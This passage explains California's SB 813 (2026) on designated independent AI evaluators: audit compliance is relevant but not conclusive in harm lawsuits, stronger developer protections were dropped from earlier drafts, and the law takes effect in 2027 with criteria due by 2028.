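California's SB 813, the September 2026 law on designating independent evaluators, gives outside verification some legal weight. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make anyone liable.

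Earlier versions of the bill included two much stronger protections for developers, both of which the legislature dropped. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the version the committee considered in April 2025 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. Another draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This is roughly the reverse of section 17, because the burden of proof would have shifted to the injured person when the developer had followed the standard.

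The signed law is closest to the Irish approach, though it applies to claims for harm and not to prosecutions. A developer can show a court its audit, but the claimant can still argue that the evaluation was poor. The law does not specify what a court should infer if a developer never had an audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office, but the state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating evaluators. The agency must then review the criteria regularly, with no fixed timetable.
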